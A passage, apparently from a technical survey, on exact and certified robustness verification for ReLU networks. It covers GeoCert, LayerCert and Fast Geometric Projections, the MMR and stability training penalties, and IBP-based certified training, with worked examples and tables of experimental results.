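A search can avoid some regions altogether if the margin there is too large to reach zero nearby. Suppose the margin g changes by at most L per unit of distance, which makes L a Lipschitz bound. From a point y, the nearest label change is then at least g(y)/L away. Jordan and colleagues add this quantity to the distance from the input x:

φ(y) = ‖y − x‖ + g(y)/L.

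The priority of a facet is the smallest value of φ on it, and the rest of GeoCert stays the same.

The search still gives the exact radius because φ never decreases along a straight line away from x. A step of length t adds t to the first term and lowers the second by at most t. Where the label changes, the margin is 0, so φ equals the distance. The proof for plain distance therefore still applies, and the smallest priority in the queue is a certificate.

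In the example network, the margin is steepest in region D, where its gradient has length √20 ≈ 4.47. With L = √20, the ℓ2 search from the origin visits only two regions:

| Region visited | New facets and their priorities | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | none; φ at the origin is 4/√20 | 0.894 |
| A | border with B, 1.671; border with C, 2.844 | 1.671 |
| B | border with D, 2.907; label change at x₁ = 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 |

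With plain distance, the search opened regions C and D before it reached the label change because their borders are closer than 2.5. Here the margin on those borders is still large enough to give both regions priorities above 2.5, so the search never opens them.

The benefit depends on how tight L is. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a simple bound of √2 × √18 = 6, which still lets the search skip C and D. With a bound above about 7.7, the search would have to visit C, and above about 11.4 it would have to visit D as well. As L grows further, the second term disappears and the search returns to its ordinary order. Jordan and colleagues take L from Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient over a given ball, so the first certificate is at least as large as Fast-Lip's own.

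With more than two classes, every rival class has its own margin and Lipschitz bound, and φ uses the smallest of the resulting values. That minimum is not convex, so the search has to solve one program per rival class for each facet, or nine per facet for ten digits. Jordan and colleagues suggest assigning priorities to whole regions instead of facets. Each visit to a region then takes one program per neuron, to find which neighbours exist, and one per rival class. For 1,024 neurons and ten classes, the number of programs per visit falls from 9,216 to 1,033.

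### Using the layers of the network

GeoCert treats the regions as an unstructured collection of polytopes. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, an algorithm that uses the way each layer subdivides the regions formed by earlier layers. LayerCert searches partial regions, each of which fixes the on/off states of units in only the first few layers.

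1. Put the first-layer region that contains x in a priority queue, at distance 0.
2. Remove the nearest partial region from the queue. If it is at least as far away as the nearest label change found so far, stop, because that label change gives the exact radius.
3. If the region fixes the states of all layers, look for the nearest label change inside it. Otherwise, find its point nearest x and add the piece that contains this point, one layer deeper, to the queue. The piece is at the same distance, so this takes no convex program.
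4. Flip each neuron of the region's deepest fixed layer in turn, leaving the earlier layers as they are. If the neighbour exists and is new, compute its distance and add it to the queue.
5. Return to step 2.

LayerCert avoids repeating the same work inside every small region. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with the neuron ReLU(h₃ − 5.5), which cuts region A in two along x₁ = 0.5. GeoCert would measure the border between A and C in two pieces, at distances 2 and 2.06 from the origin. LayerCert would measure it once, at distance 2, using a program with no inequality for the second-layer neuron.

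LayerCert also computes the distance to each region only once. The distance to a region equals the distance to the face it shares with any nearer neighbour, so checking one such face is enough. In the original example, GeoCert solves programs for the borders B–D and C–D and gets √5 both times. LayerCert records D as seen after the first and skips the second.

Lim and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the exact radius, the basic version of LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert with the same distance ordering. The proof pairs each LayerCert program with a different GeoCert program that includes all of the LayerCert program's constraints. The theorem does not cover GeoCert with the Lipschitz ordering, which can visit fewer regions.

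#### Discarding regions in groups

Ruling out a partial region saves much more work than ruling out one full region, because a partial region can contain a very large number of full regions. LayerCert rules out partial regions with interval arithmetic, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. The partial region fixes some neurons as off, which narrows the ranges.

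In the example, suppose an attack has found the label change at (2.5, 0), so only points within 2.5 of the origin matter. In region A, h₁ and h₂ are off. Since x₁ is at most 2.5, h₃ is at least 3.5 and the margin is at least 1.5, so this part of A contains no label change. In a deeper network, we would carry these bounds through the later layers, and a positive lower bound on the final margin would rule out every piece of A at once.

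A convex relaxation can also restrict the search from the start. Lim and colleagues use CROWN, which computes a linear function that is never larger than the margin anywhere in the ball. Every label change must then lie in the half-space where this function is at most 0. In the example, straight lines above h₁ and h₂ over the ball of radius 2.5 give

g ≥ 2.25 − 1.3x₁ − 0.4x₂.

The half-space where the right side is at most 0 begins 1.65 from the origin, at (1.58, 0.49), which lies in region B. The search starts there with a certificate of 1.65 and never visits A. It still has to open D, at distance 2.29, to confirm that the exact radius is 2.5.

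#### Experiments with LayerCert

Lim and colleagues tested twelve networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with two to five hidden layers of mostly 20 to 50 neurons. Each result is an average over 100 images, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. For ℓ∞, four of the networks gave the following numbers of convex programs and running times:

| Hidden layers | GeoCert | GeoCert, Lipschitz ordering | LayerCert, basic | LayerCert, pruning and CROWN |
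|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 30 | 18.0; 1.48 s | 16.4; 1.61 s | 12.1; 0.68 s | 10.5; 0.56 s |
| 3 of 20 | 3,298; 212 s | 1,055; 90 s | 1,618; 63 s | 613; 23 s |
| 2 of 50 | 1,740; 253 s | 507; 118 s | 1,620; 112 s | 378; 24 s |
| 3 of 50 | 1,567; 410 s | 924; 317 s | 3,132; 240 s | 1,844; 128 s |

Across all twelve networks, the full version of LayerCert was 2.6 to 10.4 times faster than GeoCert with distance ordering, and 1.9 to 6.5 times faster than GeoCert with Lipschitz ordering. The Lipschitz ordering always reduced the number of programs, but on easy networks this did not make up for the extra work per program.

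In the last row, LayerCert solved more programs than GeoCert. This is consistent with the theorem because every method ran out of time on at least one image for this network, and a faster method solves more programs before the limit. The averages also understate the time a complete search would take, because they count an unfinished run as 1,800 seconds.

Most of the basic version's advantage comes from the nesting. On the network with three layers of 20, GeoCert solved 3,298 programs, while a variant of LayerCert that could compute the same distance repeatedly solved 1,988. Computing each distance only once reduced this to 1,618.

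For the ℓ2 norm, the number of programs solved is a more reliable basis for comparison than the running time. On the network with five layers of 30, GeoCert solved 96 programs in 420 seconds on average, while the full version of LayerCert solved 37 in 38 seconds. Part of the difference in time comes from the solvers, because the two fastest often failed on the ℓ2 programs and the code then switched to a much slower one.

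### Replacing convex programs with distances to hyperplanes

LayerCert still has to solve a convex program for almost every border. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, avoid these programs entirely. They measure the distance to the whole hyperplane, as the one-region certificate does, even in regions that do not contain the input. Their basic algorithm checks one given radius ε:

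1. Put the activation pattern of x in a queue.
2. Take a pattern from the queue and compute its decision planes. If one of them is closer than ε, find the point p on it nearest to x. If p has a different label or lies on the network's decision boundary, answer "not robust". Otherwise, answer "unknown".
3. If no decision plane is that close, compute the distance to each neuron's hyperplane. For each one closer than ε, flip the neuron and add the new pattern to the queue unless the search has already seen it.
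4. Repeat until the queue is empty, and then answer "robust".

A hyperplane is never farther from the input than the facet that lies on it, so the search never skips a region that meets the ball. If the ball contained an adversarial example, the line segment from the input to that example would cross a decision plane in one of those regions, and the search could not return "robust".

A hyperplane may come within ε of the input even when its facet does not, and the search then visits regions outside the ball or patterns that no input has. From region A, for example, a search with a radius above 6 could cross x₁ = 6 to the pattern with h₁ and h₃ both off. Each visit takes much less computation, though, because it needs only gradients and dot products, which a graphics processor can compute for many regions at once. The first layer's hyperplanes are the same in every region, so the program computes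 them only once.

#### When the answer is "unknown"

The algorithm can fail to decide if the weight of h₁ in the example's margin is changed from −1 to +1. The margin in region A is still 4 − x₁, but in B it is constant at 3, so A's decision plane at x₁ = 4 is not a decision boundary of the network. A check with a radius of 4.5 finds that plane at distance 4 and tests the nearest point on it, (4, 0). The label there is unchanged, so the algorithm returns "unknown".

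Fromherz and colleagues also implemented a variant that records the undecided plane and continues through the rest of the queue. In this example it reaches region C, where the nearest point on the decision plane is (0.71, 2.82), at distance 2.91. That point is on the actual decision boundary, so the answer becomes "not robust".

Exploring the full queue does not help when the input is robust. At (1.1, 4) in the original example, the nearest point on D's decision plane is 1.16 away and has the same label as the input, while the exact radius is 1.24. A check with a radius of 1.2 finds no other decision plane, so the queue empties without the algorithm finding an adversarial example. The algorithm must still answer "unknown", because some other point on D's decision plane might lie both in D and in the ball. Solving one convex program would prove that none does, since the part of the plane inside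 D is 1.25 away. Fromherz and colleagues mention this fallback but did not include it in their algorithm.

The algorithm also returns "unknown" if p has a different label but has pixel values outside the allowed range.

On four MNIST networks with 100 test images each, exploring the full queue reduced the total number of "unknown" answers from 40 to 15. Fromherz and colleagues report that the longer search often found a real adversarial example. They don't report how many times the basic version timed out, so some of the formerly undecided cases may have timed out in the longer search instead of being resolved.

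#### Running times

Fromherz and colleagues compared this variant with GeoCert on adversarially trained ten-class MNIST networks. They checked robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 for 100 images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and reported median times.

| Hidden layers | Fast Geometric Projections | "Unknown" | Timeouts | GeoCert | GeoCert timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 0.012 s | 4 | 1 | 10.99 s | 9 |
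| 6 of 20 | 0.174 s | 5 | 7 | 78.93 s | 42 |
| 9 of 20 | 7.389 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 80 |
| 3 of 40 | 6.712 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 73 |

On the smallest network, the median running time is about 900 times lower than GeoCert's. Some of that speedup probably comes from the graphics processor, which is much better suited to projections than to general convex solvers. Mixed-integer programming timed out on 33 images for the smallest network and on all 100 for each of the others. It had been faster than GeoCert in Jordan and colleagues' tests, but those used two-class networks.

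The faster method reached the same answer as GeoCert on every image where GeoCert finished, except for three non-robust images on the network with three layers of 40 neurons. On the smallest network, the faster method proved that 82% of the images were both correctly classified and robust at this radius, while attacks showed that the true figure could be at most 84%.

The median does not reflect the slow cases, though. With three layers of 40, it is 6.7 seconds, but 37 images reached the time limit, so the mean is at least 44 seconds. Doubling the width of each layer from 20 to 40 raised the number of timeouts from 1 to 37. The network with six layers of 20 has the same number of neurons (120) as the one with three layers of 40, but only 7 images timed out. This fits the result of Serra and colleagues that, with many inputs, a given number of neurons can create more regions in a few wide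 layers than in many narrow ones, although two networks are weak evidence.

Reducing the computation per region therefore allows somewhat larger networks but does not stop the number of regions from growing. The location of region boundaries can affect search time more than the number of neurons does. For a Fashion-MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons, trained to keep region boundaries away from the data, the median search time was 0.025 seconds and only one image timed out.

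The method is less decisive in ℓ∞, where a hyperplane can have many nearest points and the program tests an arbitrary one. At a radius of 0.01 on the smallest network, GeoCert found that 5 of the 100 images were not robust. Fast Geometric Projections found none of these and returned "unknown" for 6 images, but it took a median of 0.004 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for GeoCert.

### Lower bounds without convex programs

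Fromherz and colleagues also adapted the method to produce a certificate instead of checking a fixed radius. The queue now returns the nearest hyperplane first, and the certificate β is the largest distance to have reached the front of the queue so far. The search stops when a decision plane reaches the front or β reaches a preset maximum.

When the search starts from the origin in the example network, β rises from 1 to 2 and then to 2.5. The search has to keep the largest value so far because the distance at the front of the queue can decrease. For example, when the search opens region C at distance 2, it adds the line x₁ = 1 to the queue. That line is 1 from the origin, although C's part of it is √5 away. The certificate stays at 2 because the search has already visited every region closer than that.

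The decision plane of region B is at the front at 2.5. The label does change at the plane's nearest point, (2.5, 0), so the certificate is exact. If the label had not changed there, β would still be a valid lower bound, but the search would have to stop. This happens at (1.1, 4), where the search stops at 1.16.

On larger Fashion-MNIST networks, Fromherz and colleagues gave this search 60 seconds per image and compared its certificates with those from Fast-Lin, which took less than two seconds. The last column is the median over images of Fast-Lin's certificate divided by the search's:

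| Hidden layers | Search, mean | Fast-Lin, mean | Fast-Lin mean ÷ search mean | Median ratio per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 500 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.63 | 0.329 |
| 5 of 500 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.25 | 0.035 |

For the network with three layers of 1,000, the region search is four times better by the means but almost 30 times better by the median ratio. This can happen if Fast-Lin's certificates are tiny for most images and much larger for a few. For example, if the search certifies 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09 for three images, and Fast-Lin certifies 0.003, 0.003 and 0.057, the means are 0.083 and 0.021, as in the table, but the median ratio is 0.0375. The third image accounts for most of Fast-Lin's mean but does not affect the median.

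Fromherz and colleagues describe their certificates as 3 to 25 times larger than those of earlier approximate methods. That range roughly matches the median ratios for two of the three networks, but the median ratio for the third is only 1.4. Measured by means instead of medians, the gains are between 1.5 and 4 times.

This result differs from the experiments by Croce and colleagues, where a relaxation gave average certificates at least as large as those from a search of up to five neighbouring regions. The search here could visit any number of regions within 60 seconds, and the networks and the relaxation were also different. It rarely finished in that time, and it proved its certificate exact for only three images on the network with four layers of 500 units and one on the network with three layers of 1,000. For those four images, Fast-Lin certified between 0.8% and 15% of the exact radius.

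## Training networks so that one region is enough

Training can move the region boundaries away from the data, so that the region containing a data point gives a larger certificate, and sometimes the exact radius, without searching other regions. Croce and colleagues designed a training penalty for this purpose, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR).

### The maximum margin regulariser

For a training point x with true class y, the penalty is

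MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − s_D(x)/γ_D).

Each term is a hinge that shrinks as the distance grows and is 0 once the distance reaches the threshold, γ_B or γ_D, so training stops pushing a boundary that is already far enough away. The thresholds matter because pushing every region boundary beyond all the data would leave a linear classifier.

The quantity s_D is a signed version of d_D that uses the true class instead of the predicted one:

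s_D(x) = min over s ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖U_y − U_s‖_q.

The sign of d_D is positive if the network classifies x correctly and negative if it does not. Without the sign, training could lower the penalty by moving a misclassified point deeper into the wrong class. At the point (1.1, 4) in the example network, d_D has magnitude 1.16. With γ_D = 2, the second hinge is 0.42 if the prediction is correct and 1.58 if it is not.

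Suppose the prediction at the origin is correct and both thresholds are 2. Then d_B = 1 contributes 0.5 to the penalty and s_D = 4 contributes nothing, so the whole penalty of 0.5 comes from the line x₁ = 1. Changing the first neuron's bias from −1 to −2 would move that line to x₁ = 2 and reduce the penalty to 0. The certificate would double to 2, and the exact ℓ2 radius would rise from 2.5 to 2.91.

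In practice, Croce and colleagues average each hinge over several of the nearest hyperplanes. With thresholds of 3 and all three neurons included, the region term at the origin is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and a training step moves both hyperplanes x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Averaging speeds up training and also helps methods that look beyond the first region. The region term starts with the nearest 10% of the neurons' hyperplanes and narrows to 2% by the end of training, while the decision term includes every rival class.

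The full loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times this averaged penalty. Croce and colleagues chose λ and the thresholds by grid search. The best thresholds were equal to each other and usually 1.5 to 2 times the target certification radius. Setting γ_D below γ_B puts more weight on enlarging the regions, so more inputs satisfy d_D ≤ d_B and get an exact radius.

### How often one region gives the exact radius

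The next table shows the percentage of test images for which one region gave the exact ℓ2 radius. The CNN has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons.

| Network | Exact, ordinary training | Exact, MMR | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC1 | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
| MNIST, FC10 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.81% | 1.87% |
| MNIST, CNN | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 1.17% |
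| Traffic signs, FC1 | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
| Traffic signs, FC10 | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 0% | 0% | 6.73% | 7.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC1 | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC10 | 0.04% | 9.90% | 10.53% | 11.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 0% | 0.09% | 8.86% | 10.30% |

The 99.97% is probably a misprint, since the paper's text gives 12,596 of 12,630 images, which is 99.73%.

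With the same penalty, FC1's average one-region certificate was 0.22 on MNIST and 0.69 on traffic signs, so the nearest region boundary was on average at least three times as far away on traffic signs. After ordinary training, the Carlini-Wagner attack also found label changes closer on traffic signs, at an average distance of 0.57 compared with 0.98 on MNIST. Both differences make d_D ≤ d_B more likely on traffic signs.

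The convolutional networks have many more neurons, and any one neuron can limit d_B. On MNIST, the CNN has roughly 4,800 neurons, compared with 1,024 in FC1.

A linear classifier would have exact radii for 100% of images, so a high percentage does not show that a network is robust. Croce and colleagues do not report how many regions the test images occupy, so FC1 may have become close to linear on traffic signs. Its average radius of 0.69 shows that it did become more robust, since this exceeds the average upper bounds for the same architecture after ordinary training (0.57), adversarial training (0.66) and Wong and Kolter's robust training (0.63), which minimises a loss based on their relaxation.

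#### Checking attacks and relaxations against exact radii

For 9.1% of the traffic signs with a known exact radius, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a distance at least 20% too large. These signs should have been easy to attack, because the network is affine all the way from each image to its nearest label change, so one step to the nearest point on the right decision plane is enough. Croce and colleagues consider the attack good in general but unreliable for individual images.

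The exact radii also exceed the lower bounds from Wong and Kolter's relaxation, by about 0.6% on traffic signs, 7% on Fashion-MNIST and 14% on MNIST, where only about 20 images qualify. Some of this gap may come from a difference in which perturbations the two methods allow. The region method considers only perturbed images with valid pixel values, and this restriction raised its own lower bounds by 20% on average. If the relaxation allows all perturbations, it bounds a smaller radius, so there would be a gap even if the relaxation were exact.

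Croce and colleagues do not separate the two effects, and the pixel limits could explain the entire gap. Recomputing the exact radii without the limits would settle this for every image where one region is still enough, and would require only the closed formula.

### Certified error under other verifiers

In the main experiments on MMR, Croce and colleagues measured robust test error, the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies or that some perturbation within a given radius can make it misclassify. Attacks give a lower bound on this error. For the upper bound, they used Wong and Kolter's relaxation instead of the one-region certificate because the relaxation certifies larger radii. In ℓ∞, they also used a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

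The table gives results for the CNN in ℓ∞ on the first 1,000 test images. Each cell shows the ordinary test error, followed by the bounds on the robust error, all in percent.

| Data and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's training | MMR | MMR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.91; 74.0–100 | 0.82; 3.0–100 | 1.26; 4.4 | 1.65; 6.0 | 1.19; 3.6 |
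| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.50; 96.0–100 | 11.54; 21.5–73.0 | 21.73; 32.4 | 14.52; 33.2–33.6 | 14.50; 26.6–30.7 |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | 7.11; 63.0–99.5 | 6.84; 29.5–81.0 | 15.56; 36.1–36.6 | 13.31; 49.5–49.6 | 14.88; 38.3–38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24.63; 91.0–100 | 27.04; 52.5–88.5 | 38.91; 46.6–48.0 | 34.61; 57.5–61.0 | 35.38; 47.9–54.2 |

MMR greatly narrows the gap between the bounds on robust error, but the error is not always low. On traffic signs, MMR alone has a robust error of about 49.5%, while attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded on only 29.5%. The adversarially trained network could be more robust, but the verifiers cannot prove it. MMR combined with adversarial training did better than MMR alone on all four datasets, and about as well as Wong and Kolter's method.

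Clean accuracy falls substantially at these radii. MMR alone raised the test error from 7.11% to 13.31% on traffic signs and from 24.63% to 34.61% on CIFAR-10. The changes in the earlier table are small because Croce and colleagues selected networks with about the same test error as ordinarily trained ones.

#### Is the region term necessary?

To test the region term, Croce and colleagues trained networks with only the decision-plane hinge and chose ones with test errors similar to those of networks trained with the full penalty. They then compared the average ℓ2 bounds on 1,000 images. The lower bounds again come from the relaxation, and the upper bounds come from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

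| Network | Both terms | Decision-plane term only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC1 | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST, FC10 | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs, FC1 | 0.69–0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs, FC10 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC1 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FC10 | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

Dropping the region term lowered the certified average for every network, by 30% to 81%. The region term's effect on the exact radius is less clear. On traffic signs, the lower bounds with both terms are above the upper bounds without the region term, so the term increased the exact radius. On Fashion-MNIST with FC1, the attack's average distance was larger without the region term, so the term may have made a smaller radius easier to prove.

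The region term is useful within MMR, but a penalty that ignores region boundaries can also make a network easier to certify, with similar results. Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier cross-Lipschitz penalty discourages large differences between the gradients of the class scores. For FC1 on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, it gave a certified robust error of at most 7.2% and a test error of 1.38%. The corresponding figures were 8.8% and 2.40% for MMR alone, and 6.4% and 1.77% for MMR with adversarial training.

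#### Why larger regions help other methods

Verification is harder when neurons are unstable, meaning that they are on at some points of the ball being checked and off at others. With U unstable neurons, an exact verifier must check 2^U cases in the worst case (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). Each neuron that becomes stable halves this number. In the example network, only h₁ is unstable on the ball of radius 1.5 around the origin. Moving the line where h₁ switches from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2 makes it stable, so the network is affine on the whole ball.

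Croce and colleagues measured how MMR training affects MIP verification, using 1,000 MNIST images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For an ordinarily trained CNN, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes and settled only 1% of the images. For networks trained with MMR at different strengths, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled 99.3% to 100%. The real speedup could be much larger, because the solver was limited to two minutes per image, which capped the total at 2,000 minutes. The 1% settled for the ordinary CNN may all be misclassified images, for which there is nothing to prove.

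### Training for stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalise unstable neurons directly. They use interval arithmetic to find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over the ball, then add the term

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the training loss. If u and l have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the term is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, their product is negative and the term is larger. For the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.5 around the origin, the first neuron's pre-activation lies between −2.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.24. The other two neurons are stable, with terms of about −0.99 and −1.

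Unlike MMR, this loss depends on the scale of the weights. If we divide the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function and the neuron is just as unstable, but the neuron's term in the loss falls from 0.24 to −0.76. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) similarly points out that the loss does not measure how far a neuron is from being stable.

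Before adding the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues used simpler methods to make their networks easier to verify. With adversarial training alone, the verifier could prove robustness on only 19 of 100 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, even with an hour for each. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights raised this to 82% of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. Removing very small weights and rarely used ReLUs raised it to 91.58%. Adding the stability loss raised it to 94.33% and cut the average solving time from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, while test accuracy fell from 98.94% to 98.68%.

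The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The stability loss nearly tripled the share of images proven robust, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy dropped from 50.69% to 40.45%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network probably became less robust even though it was easier to verify.

Croce and colleagues compared MMR with the published results of this method on the same CNN architecture. On MNIST, MMR with adversarial training had a robust error of 3.6%, while Xiao and colleagues' bounds were 4.9% and 5.7%. The first figure covers 1,000 test images and the others cover all 10,000, so they are not directly comparable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the upper bounds were nearly identical (54.2% and 54.1%), but MMR had a lower test error (35.38% against 38.88%).

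Large regions are also useful when robustness is not the main goal. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola enlarge the regions in which a network's derivatives are provably stable. People use these derivatives to explain which inputs influenced a prediction, and an explanation is hard to trust if a tiny change to the input alters it. The paper also introduces a relaxation that makes the training practical for larger models and demonstrates it on residual and recurrent networks.

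### Certificates in every norm

A network trained to be robust in one norm can be fragile in another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, extend MMR to every ℓp norm at once. Their penalty, MMR-Universal, applies the hinges only to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances.

Two norms are enough because of the geometry of a single region. Suppose an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ around the input both lie in the region and on the correct side of every decision plane. The region and each side of a plane are convex, so they also contain the convex hull of the two balls, which is the smallest convex set containing both. The label is constant on this hull. Croce and Hein prove that the largest ℓp ball inside it has radius

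ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula applies when neither ball contains the other. For ℓ2 and a whole-number ratio, it simplifies to √(ε₁ε∞).

For a 784-pixel image with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.316, while the union of the two balls contains one of radius only 0.105. To certify robustness in a particular norm, it is still better to compute d_B and d_D directly in that norm, since this gives the largest ball that fits. The theorem is more useful in training, where it reduces infinitely many norms to two.

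Croce and Hein measured robust error when an attacker may use any perturbation from an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. They again used relaxation and MIP for the upper bounds. All results are in percent:

| Data | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, MMR-Universal | Robust error, MMR-Universal | Lowest upper bound among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85 | 3.04 | 12.4–20.8 | 99.9 |
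| Fashion-MNIST | 9.32 | 18.57 | 43.5–52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 6.77 | 15.98 | 51.6–52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.29 | 46.96 | 63.8–64.6 | 98.0 |

MMR-Universal was the only method with useful guarantees on all four datasets, but its test error was at least twice that of ordinary training in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded less often against several other networks than against MMR-Universal's. For example, they succeeded 52.5% of the time against a network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Those networks may be more robust, but nobody has proved it.

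### Regions that grow during ordinary training

Regions around the data can also grow without any penalty if training continues for long enough. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked how many neurons switch near an image. They moved 0.005 from the image in both directions along 25 random perpendicular axes and counted the neurons that were on at some of these points and off at others.

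This count usually fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the bends moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Accuracy under attack began to rise at about the same stage, long after test accuracy levelled off. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, this happened after roughly 10,000 training steps.

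Batch normalisation largely prevented the effect. Humayun and colleagues argue that it places region boundaries as close to the training data as possible. Adding neurons or correctly labelled data made migration happen earlier, and randomly labelled data delayed it. Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why the bends first accumulate around the data and then move away.

The count is a poor guide to the size of a one-region certificate. In 784 dimensions, a random step of 0.005 moves only about 0.0002 towards a given hyperplane. Even the best of 25 axes typically detects only hyperplanes within about 0.0004 of the image, so a count of zero is compatible with a certificate of 0.001. Humayun and colleagues saw similar trends with larger steps but measured robustness only with projected gradient descent, an attack that gives no lower bound.

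Later work supports the claim that bends migrate. Özkan and Hirsch counted bends along segments and also found them moving from within classes to between them. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* repeats the robustness measurements on image classifiers and language models with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. It links the migration to a few hidden values that grow far larger than the rest. If such a value dominates a layer's input and the neurons give it enough weight, it pushes their pre-activations away from zero.

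To test this link, the paper sets the largest values to zero and counts the nearby switches again. In a small GPT model, the count rose from 11.65 to 43.09, while zeroing the same number of random values barely changed it (11.62). The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. But accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63.48% to 25.98%, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the model. The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, but not the attention or normalisation layers of these language models.

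### Certified training today

The leading methods now optimise a bound on the network's output over the whole ball. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the state of the art as relying on interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains the network on the worst-case class scores that interval arithmetic allows.

An advantage of IBP over MMR is that it allows neurons to switch if the label is safe anyway. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.5 around the origin, h₁ is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and h₃ is at least 4.5, so the margin is at least 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2. MMR with thresholds of 2 would still penalise the line x₁ = 1, although the label is safe on both sides of it. In this network, intervals certify every radius up to the exact value of 13/6, because the same corner of the ball is worst for all three neurons. In larger networks, the intervals are often very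 loose, and training has to tighten them.

Recent methods reduce the accuracy lost to this training by mixing in adversarial examples. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) add distillation, in which the network also learns to match the outputs of an adversarially trained one. ReLU networks do not get the best results in every setting. SortNet, a non-ReLU network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, does particularly well on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 but is less competitive at smaller radii.

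Low clean accuracy is still a problem. CTBench, a benchmark that tunes each training method with up to 250 evaluations, showed that earlier papers had understated the certified accuracy many methods could reach. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that this tuning often favoured certified accuracy and markedly reduced clean accuracy on some datasets.

None of these losses contains d_B, but related terms are still in use. IBP-R penalises the area of the convex sets that replace unstable neurons, which stable neurons don't need. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* adds distillation to several methods, including IBP-R. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) proposes a new loss for stabilising neurons and reports higher verified accuracy than with Xiao and colleagues' loss.

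Stability terms are also used outside robustness. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* uses one to train networks that replace functions that take a lot of computation in optimisation problems. A mixed-integer solver must then handle the trained network, and each unstable neuron adds a binary variable. For the same kind of application, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies the ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which is already common in training and also makes more neurons stable.

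## Choosing between region search and methods that bound the whole ball

A verifier can cover many activation regions in one calculation by replacing the network with a simpler function that never exceeds the network's margin. This calculation rarely gives the exact radius, but its running time does not grow with the number of regions. Region search visits regions one at a time, so their number limits its use on large networks.

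### Interval bounds

To apply interval arithmetic to the example network, take the ℓ2 ball of radius r around the origin, with r between 2 and 6. Each input lies between −r and r, so h₁ is at most r − 1, h₂ is at most r − 2 and h₃ is at least 6 − r. Therefore

g ≥ (6 − r) − (r − 1) − 4(r − 2) − 2 = 13 − 6r.

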